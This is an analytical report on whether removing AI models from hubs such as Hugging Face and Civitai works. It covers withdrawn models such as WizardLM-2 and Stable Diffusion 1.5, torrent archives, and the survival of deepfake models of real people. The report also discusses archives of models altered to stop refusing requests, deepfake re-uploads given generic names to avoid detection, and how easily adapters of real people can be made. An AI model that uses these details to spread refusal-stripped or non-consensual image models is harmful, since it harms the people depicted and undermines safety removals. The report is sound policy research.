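The second attempt came on August 29, 2024, when Runway voluntarily deleted the model from Hugging Face. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that Stanford researchers had called this version of Stable Diffusion the most popular model for generating explicit images. One of them, David Thiel, wanted developers to stop distributing models that could still produce child abuse imagery. Runway called the deletion a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained, and didn't mention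 his concern.

By September 7, nine days later, a community account on the same hub had a copy of Stable Diffusion v1.5 online. In November 2025, that account's *SD v1.5* page on Hugging Face showed about 2.36 million downloads, a count that normally covers the previous month. Many of these downloads probably came from programs that fetch the model automatically, not from new users, but the model was almost certainly still in wide use. Comfy-Org hosts a second copy, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, which it describes as an archive for testing older models. It says one of the files is identical to Runway's original, with the same hash.

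Hugging Face could find an identical file by comparing hashes, without fingerprinting. The copy stayed up because nobody with the power to remove it chose to, and the model's licence allowed people to share it. We can therefore learn very little from Runway's deletion about whether a hub could keep the model off its servers if it wanted to.

The deletion did cause some inconvenience, because programs that looked for the original address stopped working. In a 2025 forum thread, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, reported that the page showed an error and that there was no longer any licence to accept. Another user replied with the name of a repository that had the same content.

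### WizardLM-2: withdrawal after a missed test

Of these cases, WizardLM-2 most closely resembles a release under a mandatory testing rule, because Microsoft already required its models to be tested before release. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) quotes a report by the technology news site The Information that a Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before Microsoft published it. The board checked, among other things, whether a model would create violent or disturbing content.

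On April 15, 2024, Microsoft researchers released two versions of WizardLM-2 on Hugging Face, with 7 billion and 141 billion weights, and promised a third. They withdrew both within hours. Replying to a user who had noticed that the weights were gone, the WizardLM team apologised and said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing because it was unfamiliar with a new release process. The team wrote that it would finish the test quickly and publish the model again. Android Authority quotes the same apology from a post dated April 16. About ten months later, the team's Hugging Face page still carried the promise, but its recent posts included no re-release.

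A few hours is not long to copy the larger version of the model. At two bytes per weight, it takes up about 282 GB, which would take more than three hours to download on a 200 Mbit/s home connection. The smaller version would take less than ten minutes. Anyone who saved the larger version in time must have started early or used a faster connection, such as a rented server. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people did save it and re-uploaded the model to GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft declined to comment.

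Companies had copies too. OctoAI, which sold access to models on its own servers, had put WizardLM-2 online shortly before Microsoft withdrew it, and kept the service running under a name that did not mention WizardLM. OctoAI observed that the withdrawal had increased demand, because users assumed that a model that hadn't been tested for toxicity must be especially toxic.

OctoAI then had another company, Vijil, run the kind of test that Microsoft had skipped. Vijil gave the model 9,900 prompts chosen to provoke offensive answers. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33, better than the 89.46 for the freely available model on which Microsoft had based it. Both companies had a commercial interest, and the test covered insults, threats and similar content, not whether the model could help with a serious crime. If the result is right, the copies probably added little toxicity to what people could already download,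 though nobody who re-uploaded the model on the first day could have known that.

Microsoft had few legal means of getting the copies removed. It had released both versions under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, so a copyright notice would have been weak unless Microsoft could show that its researchers had no authority to grant that licence. Hugging Face could still have acted under its own rules. In July 2026, more than two years after the withdrawal, it still hosted a re-upload under the alpindale account, *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, which had been downloaded 9,808 times in the previous month.

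The failure happened at publication. Microsoft relied on the team to remember its rule, and Hugging Face accepted the files without asking for evidence of a test. If either company had held the release back for a day, there would have been no public copy to track down.

### Reports from 2026

More recent reports have less evidence behind them, and one was false. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled two of its AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government ordered it to cut off foreign users. Anthropic does not publish the weights of these models. A post on X then claimed that Fable 5 was available as a 3.4 TB file on a well-known torrent site, and the rumour spread widely. PJ Media's *Why Did the Smartest AI in the World Just Go Dark?* (2026), an article on a US opinion site, traced the rumour to a prank. Other X users had pointed out that a search of the torrent site found no such file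 and that the category shown in the post's screenshot did not exist.

Reporters covering the LLaMA leak could speak to people who had run the files and to one who had compared them with the originals. A screenshot provides neither kind of evidence, but a count of leaks based on social media would have included this claimed leak.

Microsoft reportedly removed the official repositories for Mage-Flow, its family of small image models, and users responded by sharing mirrors. This account comes from 0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, an unsigned summary that was online in July 2026 and gives no reason for the removal. If the summary is accurate, the case resembles that of WizardLM-2, but a single anonymous page is weak evidence.

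### Comparing the five main cases

| Model | Who acted, and on what ground | How fast | About a week later | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Hugging Face, because of harmful output | Gate within days, then a full block | Copies on other sites | Blocked page still listed in April 2025; similar gated model by August 2026 |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Meta, on copyright | Download link disabled within 2 hours of Presser's post; script removed after 17 days | Torrents available; model running on home computers | Still public in June 2023, according to two senators; Meta has since released newer models |
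| Miqu, 2024 | Mistral asked only for credit | No takedown | Converted copy online | Converted copy still online in November 2024 |
| WizardLM-2, 2024 | Microsoft, because of a missed test | Within hours | Re-uploads on GitHub and Hugging Face | Re-upload with 9,808 monthly downloads in July 2026 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2024 | Runway, as a "planned deprecation" | About two years after release | Re-upload on the same hub by day nine | Re-upload showing 2.36 million downloads in November 2025 |

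Copies survived in all five cases, whether the removal came after hours or after two years. This is weak evidence that takedowns don't work, because only Meta is known to have pursued copies that other people had posted, and its notices came too late and missed the main sources. In the other four cases, Hugging Face blocked one repository, Microsoft and Runway deleted their own, and Mistral took no action.

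Copies also survived in different places. Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and WizardLM-2 stayed on Hugging Face, where a casual user could find them with a search. Copies of GPT-4chan moved to other sites after Hugging Face itself objected to the model. This is consistent with the idea that a hub can make a model harder to get if it chooses to, though one model is hardly enough to establish that.

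### Why famous cases can mislead

All five models were well known before anyone tried to remove them, or became so within days. More people want a well-known model, more already have a copy, and more will re-upload it to make a point. Journalists are also more likely to write about a model that reappears than one that disappears. If a student deletes an obscure model and nobody has a copy, journalists don't cover it and there is usually no forum thread about it.

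Some invented numbers show how large this effect could be. Suppose that developers and hubs withdraw 1,000 models, 50 of them famous. Users re-upload 45 of the famous ones but only 19 of the other 950. Someone who studies only the famous models will find that 90% came back, while the share across all 1,000 is 6.4%.

Reports may also understate how widely a withdrawn model survives, because people can share it in private groups or keep it on a company server, where no reporter will see it. Determined users may still be able to get a model that seems to have vanished, although casual users can't.

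Case reports also don't show how many people a removal stopped. A surviving copy proves that access was possible, but not that everyone who wanted the model found it. Presser guessed that thousands of people had used his copy of LLaMA, but nobody counted those who reached a dead link and gave up. The figure of 2.36 million downloads for Stable Diffusion 1.5 would be more useful if it could be compared with downloads in the month before Runway deleted the original.

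To estimate how often removal works, a researcher would have to list the models on a hub before any disappeared, then record which ones were removed and search for copies of each. That sample would include obscure models that nobody wrote about. Comparing downloads before and after each removal would also give some idea of how many users the copies did not reach.

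## Torrents as a chosen channel: Mistral's releases and the 2026 catalogues

The LLaMA torrent was a leak, but some developers and archivists openly use torrents for models that anyone may share. Mistral, the French company whose Miqu model leaked in 2024, is the best-known developer to do so. In 2026, several new sites began listing torrents of models from Hugging Face in case the hub removes them.

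### Mistral's three magnet links

Mistral published its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023. According to 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*, the company posted a magnet link on Twitter on Tuesday, September 26. Its formal announcement, *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), is dated the next day. It releases the model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and doesn't mention the torrent.

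The torrent was not the only source for long. By September 28, people could also download the model from Mistral's blog, according to *Mistral AI Releases Generative AI Model Competitor to Meta's Llama 2* (Crouse, 2023). The model also had a page on Hugging Face by the time 404 Media wrote about it that week.

*Mistral AI's Inaugural Large Language Model Now Available to a Global Audience*, a blog post from September 29, 2023, gives the torrent's size as 13.4 GB and says it had several hundred seeders. If 300 seeders each uploaded at 20 Mbit/s, the home speed in the earlier examples, they could send out a full copy every 18 seconds, or about 4,800 a day, not counting what the downloaders uploaded. So if Hugging Face had refused to host Mistral 7B until someone tested it, the torrent alone could have supplied thousands of people in the first week.

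The main complaint about the release was the lack of testing. Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, collected the model's answers to 178 questions and found that it would readily discuss subjects such as the benefits of ethnic cleansing. He told 404 Media that Mistral had either run no safety evaluations or decided not to publish them. Mistral then added a note to its website and the Hugging Face page saying that the model had no moderation mechanism. It could not add the note to the torrent without creating a different torrent, so someone who used only the original magnet link would not have seen it.

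404 Media described the torrent as "essentially impossible to censor or delete from the internet" as long as someone keeps seeding it. It had several hundred seeders in the first week. That count doesn't show how many stayed, and the general studies of torrents found that many lose all their seeders within a month.

Mistral used the same method for Mixtral 8x7B on December 8, 2023. According to Willison's *Mixtral of experts*, the company posted a link to an 87 GB torrent without any context and published a full description three days later. Until then, people had to work out what the model was from its files. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI bucks release trend by dropping torrent link* (2023) cites a Reddit post that had already identified it as a combination of eight smaller networks, or "experts", two of which process each piece of text. Mistral later offered the model on Hugging Face, but neither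 Willison nor VentureBeat gives the date.

The third torrent, in April 2024, contained Mixtral 8x22B and was 281 GB. Willison (2024), in *Mistral tweet a magnet link for mixtral-8x22b*, called posting a bare link Mistral's "now standard operating procedure". VentureBeat reported that the model appeared on Hugging Face soon after the post, and that Together AI, which runs models on its own servers, also offered it. People could therefore download the model without a torrent, or try it without downloading it.

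### Publicity, bandwidth and independence

The torrents brought Mistral a lot of attention. Mixtral 8x7B came out the same week as Google's Gemini, while critics were attacking one of Google's demonstration videos as staged. Jay Scambler, an open-source AI advocate, told VentureBeat that Mistral's release had generated "quite a bit of buzz which I think is the point". Willison called it a neat marketing trick. A commentator quoted by Gizmodo thought Mistral had understood its audience of engineers, who liked getting the files with no blog post and "no sizzle".

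Saving bandwidth is a less convincing motive. A swarm can deliver a file as large as Mixtral 8x22B far faster than a single modest server, but Hugging Face hosted the model almost at once. The torrent may have reduced the load on Hugging Face in the first hours, though the accounts of the three releases don't include download counts for either route.

Volunteers with ordinary home computers also had little reason to keep Mixtral 8x22B's 281 GB on their disks after the excitement had passed, because few of them could run the version in the torrent. Mistral AI's documentation page *Model weights* lists 300 GB as the minimum graphics memory for a later version of the same size, although quantised copies need much less.

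404 Media found it hard not to read the first magnet link as an ideological statement. Mistral's announcement partly supports this reading, since it called community development the surest way to "fight censorship and bias". But if Mistral wanted its models to be independent of any host, it didn't keep using torrents to achieve this. In October 2025 its documentation listed 32 model versions and no torrents. The 16 newest, from September 2024 on, had only a Hugging Face link. Of the 16 older ones, 14 had a direct download, either alongside a Hugging Face link or on its own.

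Hugging Face was therefore the only listed source for 18 of the 32. Other people had copies of many of them, and the old magnet links may still have worked, but Mistral was relying on the hub more than it had in 2023. It seems to have stopped using torrents while continuing to release open weights. According to AIAIAI.FYI's news feed *Open source*, it released Clipstral, a small model for searching images and video, under Apache 2.0 around the start of December 2026.

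### Fears about Hugging Face in 2026

Archivists took up torrents for a different reason. After Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, some technology writers began advising people to save the models they cared about. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late* describes a series of such warnings between August and November 2026. The most alarming came from the blogger Da7em, who predicted that the hub would shut down if Jensen Huang lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive. He advised people to download 4-bit quantised copies to save space, and to keep even models that their computers couldn't yet run.

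Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, replied, "We're not going anywhere!" Huang did then leave Nvidia for nearly three weeks, and Hugging Face stayed online. The prediction was poor, but the general advice to keep a copy of anything important doesn't depend on it.

Qazinform also cites an October report by the publication Hive Security that Hugging Face had taken down a modified version of GLM-5.3, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, for violating its content policy. Hive Security stressed that there was no evidence that Nvidia was involved.

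Two of the new sites, Pirate Face and LibreAGI, have made enough information public for outsiders to compare their promises with their stock.

### Pirate Face: permanent torrents with few seeders

Pirate Face turns models from Hugging Face into torrents and publishes the magnet links. Anyone can browse, download and seed without an account. Its home page, *Turn AI into torrents that live forever*, promises links "that can never be taken down". The links may well last, but people can use them to download a model only if someone is seeding it.

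On September 20, 2026, the home page showed nine trending models, eight of them with a seeder count. The table's last column estimates how long those seeders would take to send one complete copy if each uploaded at 20 Mbit/s.

| Model | Size | Seeders | Time to send one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 765 GB | 1 | 85 hours |
| Xing4.0-29B-A4B | 62 GB | 1 | 7 hours |
| Ternary-Bonsai-2-27B | 54 GB | 1 | 6 hours |
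| Qwen3.8-27B (quantised copy) | 12 GB | 3 | 27 minutes |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56 GB | 7 | 53 minutes |
| Unlimited-OCR | 6.7 GB | 7 | 6 minutes |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 91 MB | 7 | 5 seconds |
| laya | 843 MB | 9 | 37 seconds |

The site had chosen to feature these models, so the rest of its catalogue probably has fewer seeders. Sample displays of the service on the same page show models with 1,240 and 1,800 seeders, both more than a hundred times the highest real count in the table.

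If each seeder were online 30% of the time, the availability formula implies that a model with one seeder would be available 30% of the time, a model with seven 92%, and a model with nine 96%. These estimates may be too pessimistic, because seeder counts normally include only computers online at that moment, so more people may hold copies, and some seeders may be servers that run all day. But if the only seeder of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was someone at home, that person would have to stay connected for three and a half days to pass on a single copy. Most of the seeders that Kaune and colleagues studied left within hours.

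Pirate Face's torrents work better than you would expect from their seeder counts because the user's software can fetch directly from Hugging Face whatever the seeders don't supply. This makes downloads fast and reliable now, but a successful download is no evidence that the seeders could have supplied the file themselves. If Hugging Face removed the model, this fallback would disappear just as people started to need the torrent.

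The two channels also differ greatly in scale. Next to Qwen3.8-27B, Pirate Face shows what appears to be Hugging Face's download count for the past month, 7.3 million, or more than 240,000 a day. The seven seeders could send out about 27 copies a day at first, although the swarm would speed up as downloaders began to upload. Automatic downloads inflate Hugging Face's figure, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

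Pirate Face also depends on Hugging Face for its models. Submitters need a Hugging Face account, and the model must already be on the hub. The site plans to let people publish directly, but this was not yet possible in September. It accepts only models under the permissive Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, although a mocked-up command on its home page shows a user fetching Meta's Llama 4, which is under neither. By the site's count, more than 669,000 models are eligible, a little over a fifth of the roughly three million on Hugging Face, but eligible models don't necessarily have seeders.

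### LibreAGI: a small private archive

LibreAGI, by contrast, admits only members. Alvy (2026) compares it to Noah's ark in *LibreAGI, el arca de Noé de los modelos de inteligencia artificial*, an article on the Spanish blog Microsiervos. The most careful account is *LibreAGI* (Park, 2026), a review posted on December 1 on the forum of PyTorch Korea, a community around a widely used AI programming library. Park downloaded the site's public catalogue and checked every entry.

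New members need an invitation, or must apply and say which models they would seed. They earn credit according to a model's size and how long they seed it, and get four times the basic rate when theirs is the only live copy. Each member counts as one copy, however many computers they use. The credit gives members a reason to keep seeding unpopular models, an incentive that ordinary torrents lack.

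On November 30, the catalogue contained 33 items totalling about 936 GB. Thirty were models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Twenty-three of the items were models altered so that they no longer refuse requests, and these took up about 391 GB. The whole archive would just fit on a one-terabyte disk, so a single dedicated member could seed all of it. The largest item was 84.5 GB, so the catalogue had nothing on the scale of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

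Park found that the file sizes and hashes of all 33 items matched those on Hugging Face, so the catalogue describes the real files. More than two thirds of the items are models that a hub could plausibly remove for safety reasons, which shows what the members most want to preserve.

LibreAGI shows only its members how many copies exist, and Park could not check whether anyone was seeding. The site doesn't name its operator. Its domain was registered in October 2023, but the Internet Archive first saved the page on November 1, 2026, so there is hardly any public record of how well the service has kept files available.

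All 30 Hugging Face repositories that LibreAGI's items came from were still online on December 1, and none was gated. Anyone who wanted one of the 23 altered models could get it more easily from Hugging Face than from LibreAGI. An archive has to copy a model before it disappears, so this doesn't mean LibreAGI has failed. But for now it serves as a backup in case models are removed, and it has not widened anyone's access.

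It would also serve a narrower group than a public torrent. LibreAGI's torrents are set so that a user's software finds other members only through LibreAGI's own tracker, not through the shared directory that magnet links rely on. Someone who finds a dead page on Hugging Face therefore can't just paste in a link and has to be admitted as a member first.

The tracker is thus a central point that someone could shut down. To guard against this, the public catalogue includes the list of piece hashes for every torrent, with a digital signature. Another site could use the lists to set up a new tracker for the same swarms, but it would still have to reach the members who hold the files. LibreAGI reports that it keeps members' network addresses only in temporary memory. That protects members from anyone who seizes the server, but it would slow rebuilding.

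### Other catalogues and their predecessors

Alvy names two similar sites, LLM Torrents and DrForbin, and argues that the libraries as a whole will survive even if some fail. This is reasonable only for models that several libraries hold independently.

Two more catalogues were online in August 2026. Hugging Bay's *Find And Download Open AI* offers ordinary downloads from its own servers but not gated models, so it is little help to someone trying to get around a gate. llama.garden lists torrents and has a form for reporting those without seeders. To discourage spam, the user's computer must first spend about ten seconds on a calculation. An unsigned summary, *Llama.garden Introduces BitTorrent and Web Seeds for Decentralized LLM Distribution*, describes its torrents as also drawing on Hugging Face's servers. If that is right, its users, like Pirate Face's, would have difficulty telling whether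 a torrent works because other users are seeding it or because Hugging Face still hosts the files.

Earlier projects of this kind did not last long. AI Torrent published torrents of popular models from an account on Hugging Face itself. In April 2025, its archived page showed one team member, and its latest updates were from June 2024. LlamaTor, a program for sharing models by torrent, had received no new code since January 2025, according to a June 2026 record on ecosyste.ms, which tracks software projects.

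### Testing a catalogue before a removal

The modified GLM-5.3 that Hugging Face removed would have been a useful test, but its licence may exclude it from both Pirate Face and LibreAGI. Pirate Face accepts only Apache 2.0 and MIT, and LibreAGI accepts those two and one of Qwen's licences. The original GLM-5.3 has its own licence, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models. Modified versions usually carry the licence of the original. Licence labels are not always accurate, though. Park found four quantised Qwen models that LibreAGI listed as Apache 2.0 but that were listed on Hugging Face as following the base model's licence. A mislabelled copy of a removed model could be accepted in the same way.

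Researchers could learn more without waiting for a removal. They could choose a sample of ordinary models from a public catalogue, block their own computers from contacting Hugging Face, and record how many downloads finish from the seeders alone. Repeating this every week for several months would show how quickly the swarms shrink. The sample should include obscure models as well as those on the home page. A member would have to run the test for LibreAGI.

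Such a test would still not show how a removal would change people's behaviour. News of the removal might attract new seeders, as it brought more customers to OctoAI when Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2. If the model was removed because it was illegal, existing seeders might delete their copies instead. A swarm that supplied a harmless model well in a test could therefore do much better or much worse after a real removal.

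A hub would limit these catalogues more by refusing a model at upload than by removing it later. Pirate Face and LibreAGI accept only models that are already on Hugging Face, so under their current rules neither could list an untested model that Hugging Face had refused. Its developer could still post a magnet link, as Mistral did in 2023, but would have to find the first seeders without the hub's help.

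## Civitai's 2025 ban and where the banned models went

In May 2025 Civitai, the busiest site for sharing image models, took down every model made to depict a real person. Researchers had counted these models a few months earlier, and others searched for copies afterwards, so the ban is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on what happens when a large hub changes its rules. The catalogues that appeared in 2026 have not yet faced a large removal.

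The ban's effect is hard to isolate because the studies before and after it counted different things and other events happened in the same weeks. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes two of these events. On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. About a week later, MrDeepfakes, a large site for fake pornography, lost a service provider and closed.

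### The models before the ban

Civitai had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million monthly visitors in November 2024, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). It prohibited sexual images of real people on its own pages but accepted adapters for generating images of particular people. It allowed these adapters if the sample images on their pages were not explicit, and it had no control over what people made with them on their own computers.

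Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, called this a loophole and measured its use. They used Civitai's API, which lets programs query the site, to collect every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". An initial check had shown that nearly all such models were meant to produce realistic pictures of an identifiable person. They found 34,439 models, which together had been downloaded 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Some of the people were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

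Another count, based on a different label, gave almost the same result. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected the records of 231,252 Civitai models as of January 19, 2025, and found 33,804 adapters with a "person of interest" flag. The number was growing fast, as Hawkins and colleagues counted almost 2,400 new celebrity models in December 2024.

Hawkins and colleagues used a narrower sample to compare Civitai with Hugging Face. They searched both hubs for models named after Stable Diffusion or Flux, two popular families of image generator. They then dropped the models that few people had downloaded and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349.

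| | Civitai | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion models in the sample | 7,119 | 3,872 |
| Of these, models of real people | 799 | 11 |
| Flux models in the sample | 3,072 | 1,286 |
| Of these, models of real people | 1,085 | 186 |
| Downloads of the real-person models | 1.48 million in total | 78,000 in one month |

Civitai had nearly ten times as many models of real people as Hugging Face, but the difference in downloads is harder to judge. Civitai counts all downloads since a model was uploaded, while Hugging Face's figure covers only the past month. Civitai's 1.48 million downloads average about 57,000 a month over the 26 months to December 2024, less than Hugging Face's 78,000. That average understates Civitai's monthly downloads at the end of 2024, because many of its Flux models were only a few months old, and automatic downloads probably inflate the Hugging Face figure.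 The sample also leaves out most of Civitai's 34,439 celebrity models, since many had only a person's name in the title. Still, people were already downloading models of real people from Hugging Face before Civitai banned such models.

### Two policy changes and the card companies

Civitai changed its rules twice in a month. On April 23, 2025, it banned several kinds of content, including depictions of incest and self-harm. It kept models of real people up but made them harder to find and stopped their creators from earning money from them, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

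The ban on models and images based on real people followed on May 22. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) applied it to all such content, however innocent, including fan art of Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. Uploaders would keep access to their own models for a short time before Civitai removed them.

Payment companies had a large part in both changes. Civitai wrote the April rules under pressure from its card processor, which dropped it anyway. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that card payments would stop on May 23, after which users could not start new memberships or buy Buzz, the credits Civitai sells at 1,000 to the dollar. Users spend Buzz on generating images and paying others to make things. Civitai called the ban on real people "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and had to complete it that week. It also cited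 the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had just signed, and the European Union's AI Act.

404 Media had reported on the misuse of Civitai's models since 2023, but Civitai kept this rule until its income was threatened, then changed it within days. It still had no new payment processor in July.

After the ban, many creators moved their models to Tensor.Art, which had a tool for importing them from Civitai, but Tensor.Art soon came under the same pressure. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025) reported in July that Tensor.Art was "temporarily" restricting pornographic and celebrity models and had turned off the import tool. Tensor.Art blamed card organisations and regulators. The two hubs are separate companies with separate rules, but both needed to take card payments, so their decisions were not independent in the way the earlier survival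 formula assumes. Card companies have much less leverage over an archive run by volunteers who charge nothing.

### What the archivists saved

Users had begun saving models earlier in May, when Civitai first mentioned pressure from its payment processor. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (404 Media, 2025), Maiberg reported that more than 100 people had joined a chat server for the effort. Civitai then made many models of real people inaccessible sooner than these users had expected. One archivist said there were "many thousands such models which cannot be backed up". In a Telegram channel for people who make non-consensual pornography, one prolific member complained of being badly affected by the removals.

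By July, the archivists' chat server had hundreds of members, and they were re-uploading models to Hugging Face in batches. Wagner and Cetinic gave 404 Media a spreadsheet listing the name, old address and file hash of each model Civitai had deleted. A reporter entered these into a lookup site the archivists had built and found more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000, so the reporter found public copies of about one in ten.

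(The figure of 50,000 is well above the counts from around the start of the year. At December's rate of uploads, four more months would have added nearly 10,000 models, which explains part of the difference.)

The one-in-ten estimate is rough and probably low. 404 Media didn't say how many of the deleted models the reporter had looked up, and the archivists were still adding to their collection. The lookup site also couldn't show copies in private groups or on users' disks. Even so, the estimate is a better guide to what happens to an ordinary model than the histories of LLaMA or Stable Diffusion 1.5, because the ban covered a whole category, including thousands of models nobody had written about. Copies of all five famous models survived, but nobody has shown that public copies exist for most of the models Civitai banned.

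But the archivists may have saved the most popular models. The 100 most downloaded celebrity models listed by Hawkins and colleagues made up only 0.3% of the models but almost 10% of the downloads (1.43 million). If the archivists saved popular models first, the 5,000 re-uploads could cover much more than a tenth of the former demand. A researcher could check this by matching the list of re-uploads to Civitai's old download counts.

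A lost adapter is also easier to replace than a lost language model. Hawkins and colleagues found model descriptions and tutorials claiming that people could make an adapter with 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. This matters less for people who lack the skill or don't want to make the effort. Before the ban, Civitai let users post "bounties" offering Buzz for a model or image they wanted. Ghosh and colleagues examined 4,847 bounties posted up to January 2025 and confirmed that 323 asked for depictions of real people. Those customers depended on the hub to find someone who could do the work.

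Supply was concentrated too. Of the 2,804 users who had uploaded a celebrity model to Civitai, one had posted 975 models, while about half had posted a single model. If the most productive users kept their files and found another host, they could restore many models quickly. Models from users who had posted only one were more likely to disappear for good, unless an archivist had saved them.

Comparing the 5,000 re-uploads with the 197 models of real people that Hawkins and colleagues had found on Hugging Face does not show how much the number there grew. Hawkins and colleagues searched for models by name, and the archivists gave their re-uploads names such as "LORA" or "Test model". The same search after the ban would have missed most of the copies, and it may have missed some earlier models as well.

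### Did the models migrate?

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched more widely, looking on eight hubs for "Monets", their term for image models advertised for any purpose that at least one hub's rules restrict. They searched each hub for 99 keywords drawn from those rules, then used the language model GPT-5 to classify the results by their descriptions. By May 31, 2026, they had identified 23,947 Monets. Two experts checked a sample of 500 and found that GPT-5 had classified 90% correctly.

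The study counts each version of a model, and each copy on another hub, as a separate listing. The count also includes much more than the content Civitai banned in May. About three quarters of the listings are for sexual content and more than a third for material that infringes intellectual property, with some overlap. Only 935, or 4%, are models of real people. The ban must explain some of the difference from the 34,000 counted earlier on Civitai, but the study's keywords would also miss a model labeled only with a person's name or a generic term.

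Of the eight hubs, Civitai had the most listings, 10,678, and an archive index had 8,318. Wang and colleagues report that hubs mirrored 9,760 listings, or 40.76% of the total. Most of these are on the index, where every listing is a mirror by design. On the other seven hubs, only 1,442 of 15,629 listings, about 9%, have a label showing that the hub copied them from elsewhere. Developers also spread models, and 8.74% of all listings link to the same model on another hub.

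More of these models appeared in April 2025 than in any other month, which seems to show an immediate reaction to Civitai's rules. The index had 62% of that month's new listings, and 79% of those date from April 24, the day after Civitai's first policy change. All of them came from Civitai. The study doesn't give the number for that day, but Civitai itself had 451 new listings in April, which can be at most 38% of the month's total. That total was therefore at least about 1,180, and the index gained at least about 580 listings on April 24.

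Wang and colleagues call this a sudden mass migration and suggest that the new rules influenced where developers chose to publish. But a listing on the index is only a description with links, so a new one doesn't mean that a developer moved anything. Hundreds of listings in one day look more like an automated import by whoever runs the index than separate decisions by developers.

Most of the models also seem to have stayed on Civitai. The index has 5,728 listings that came from Civitai, and 997 of them had disappeared from the site by the time of the study, so more than four fifths were still available there a year later. Developers also kept using the hub, where the number of new listings barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

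Civitai's announcement may still have caused the spike, if it prompted the index's operator to back up models that the hub might later delete. The spike came four weeks before the ban on real people. If the index also gained hundreds of harmless models on April 24, such as adapters for drawing landscapes, the operator was probably importing everything. Wang and colleagues searched only for restricted uses, so their data can't show whether it did.

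The 997 models that were no longer on Civitai but could still be reached through the index make up 11.99% of the index's 8,318 listings. The study's abstract describes this as a share of all the models it found, but 997 is about 4% of that total of 23,947. Neither figure measures how likely a removed model is to survive, because calculating that requires the total number of models of these kinds that Civitai removed, including those nobody copied. The 404 Media comparison is much smaller but comes closer to measuring this because it started from a list of deleted models.

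### How few hosts hold the files

The archive index links 2,099 of its listings to copies on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues traced these links to 3,820 files in 942 repositories belonging to only 424 accounts. About a third of the repositories held more than 100 model files each. Two held identical sets of 9,982 files, close to Hugging Face's limit of 10,000 per folder.

The duplicate gives no protection if Hugging Face removes the whole collection. The files would be quick to find because the index links to them. At five minutes each, a moderator would need about 79 hours to go through the 942 repositories.

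Even then, other hosts would keep part of the collection online. The image hub SeaArt copies model files to its own servers and is a source for 5,222 of the index's listings. Tensor.Art is a source for 1,470, and several smaller hubs are sources for a few hundred in total. These counts overlap because some listings have more than one source. Access through the index to a model that has gone from Civitai therefore depends mostly on a handful of companies. The index has no published content policy or takedown procedure, and its operator could keep listing a model, but the links would stop working once those companies deleted the files.

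Hugging Face has shown little sign of attempting such a clean-up. It did not answer 404 Media's questions in July 2025. About a week later, its head of communications told Transformer that staff were always working to identify content that broke the rules, and asked the journalists to report any they knew of. The company removed some of the models they sent but did not ban the few accounts that had uploaded much of the material, and Transformer quickly found more deepfake models from the same people.

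*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) says that Hugging Face left some models up for nearly five months "despite multiple requests", which is harsher than the reporting supports. The five-month figure comes from Transformer, which was describing how long one model had been online. Transformer sent Hugging Face its links only shortly before publishing, so Hugging Face may not have known about that model for most of that period. The model must also have been on Hugging Face since about March, well before Civitai's ban. The reporting does show that Hugging Face left the re-uploads online for at least a week after 404 Media's article.

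Hugging Face's rules may be part of the reason. Hawkins and colleagues quoted a clause in its content policy against content published without the explicit consent of the people represented, which would cover nearly all models of real people. In July 2025, 404 Media found no explicit ban on such models, though the wording may have changed by then. Wang and colleagues read the rules as also permitting most of the sexual content in their study that doesn't involve children or real people. Many of the 942 repositories may therefore hold files that the company doesn't want to remove.

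### Who can still find and use them

The archivists' generic names make the copies hard to find. Someone who searches Hugging Face for a celebrity's name will not see them, and someone who does see the page can't tell what the file does. To find a particular model, users have to know about the separate lookup site. Wang and colleagues found that 80% of the 942 repositories had no description or an empty one, and that only 12% of the repositories they examined carried Hugging Face's warning label for adult content. Users are unlikely to report a page with no description, which helps the copies stay online. But because the copies are so hard to find, they also lose most of the casual visitors who used to come across such models while browsing Civitai.

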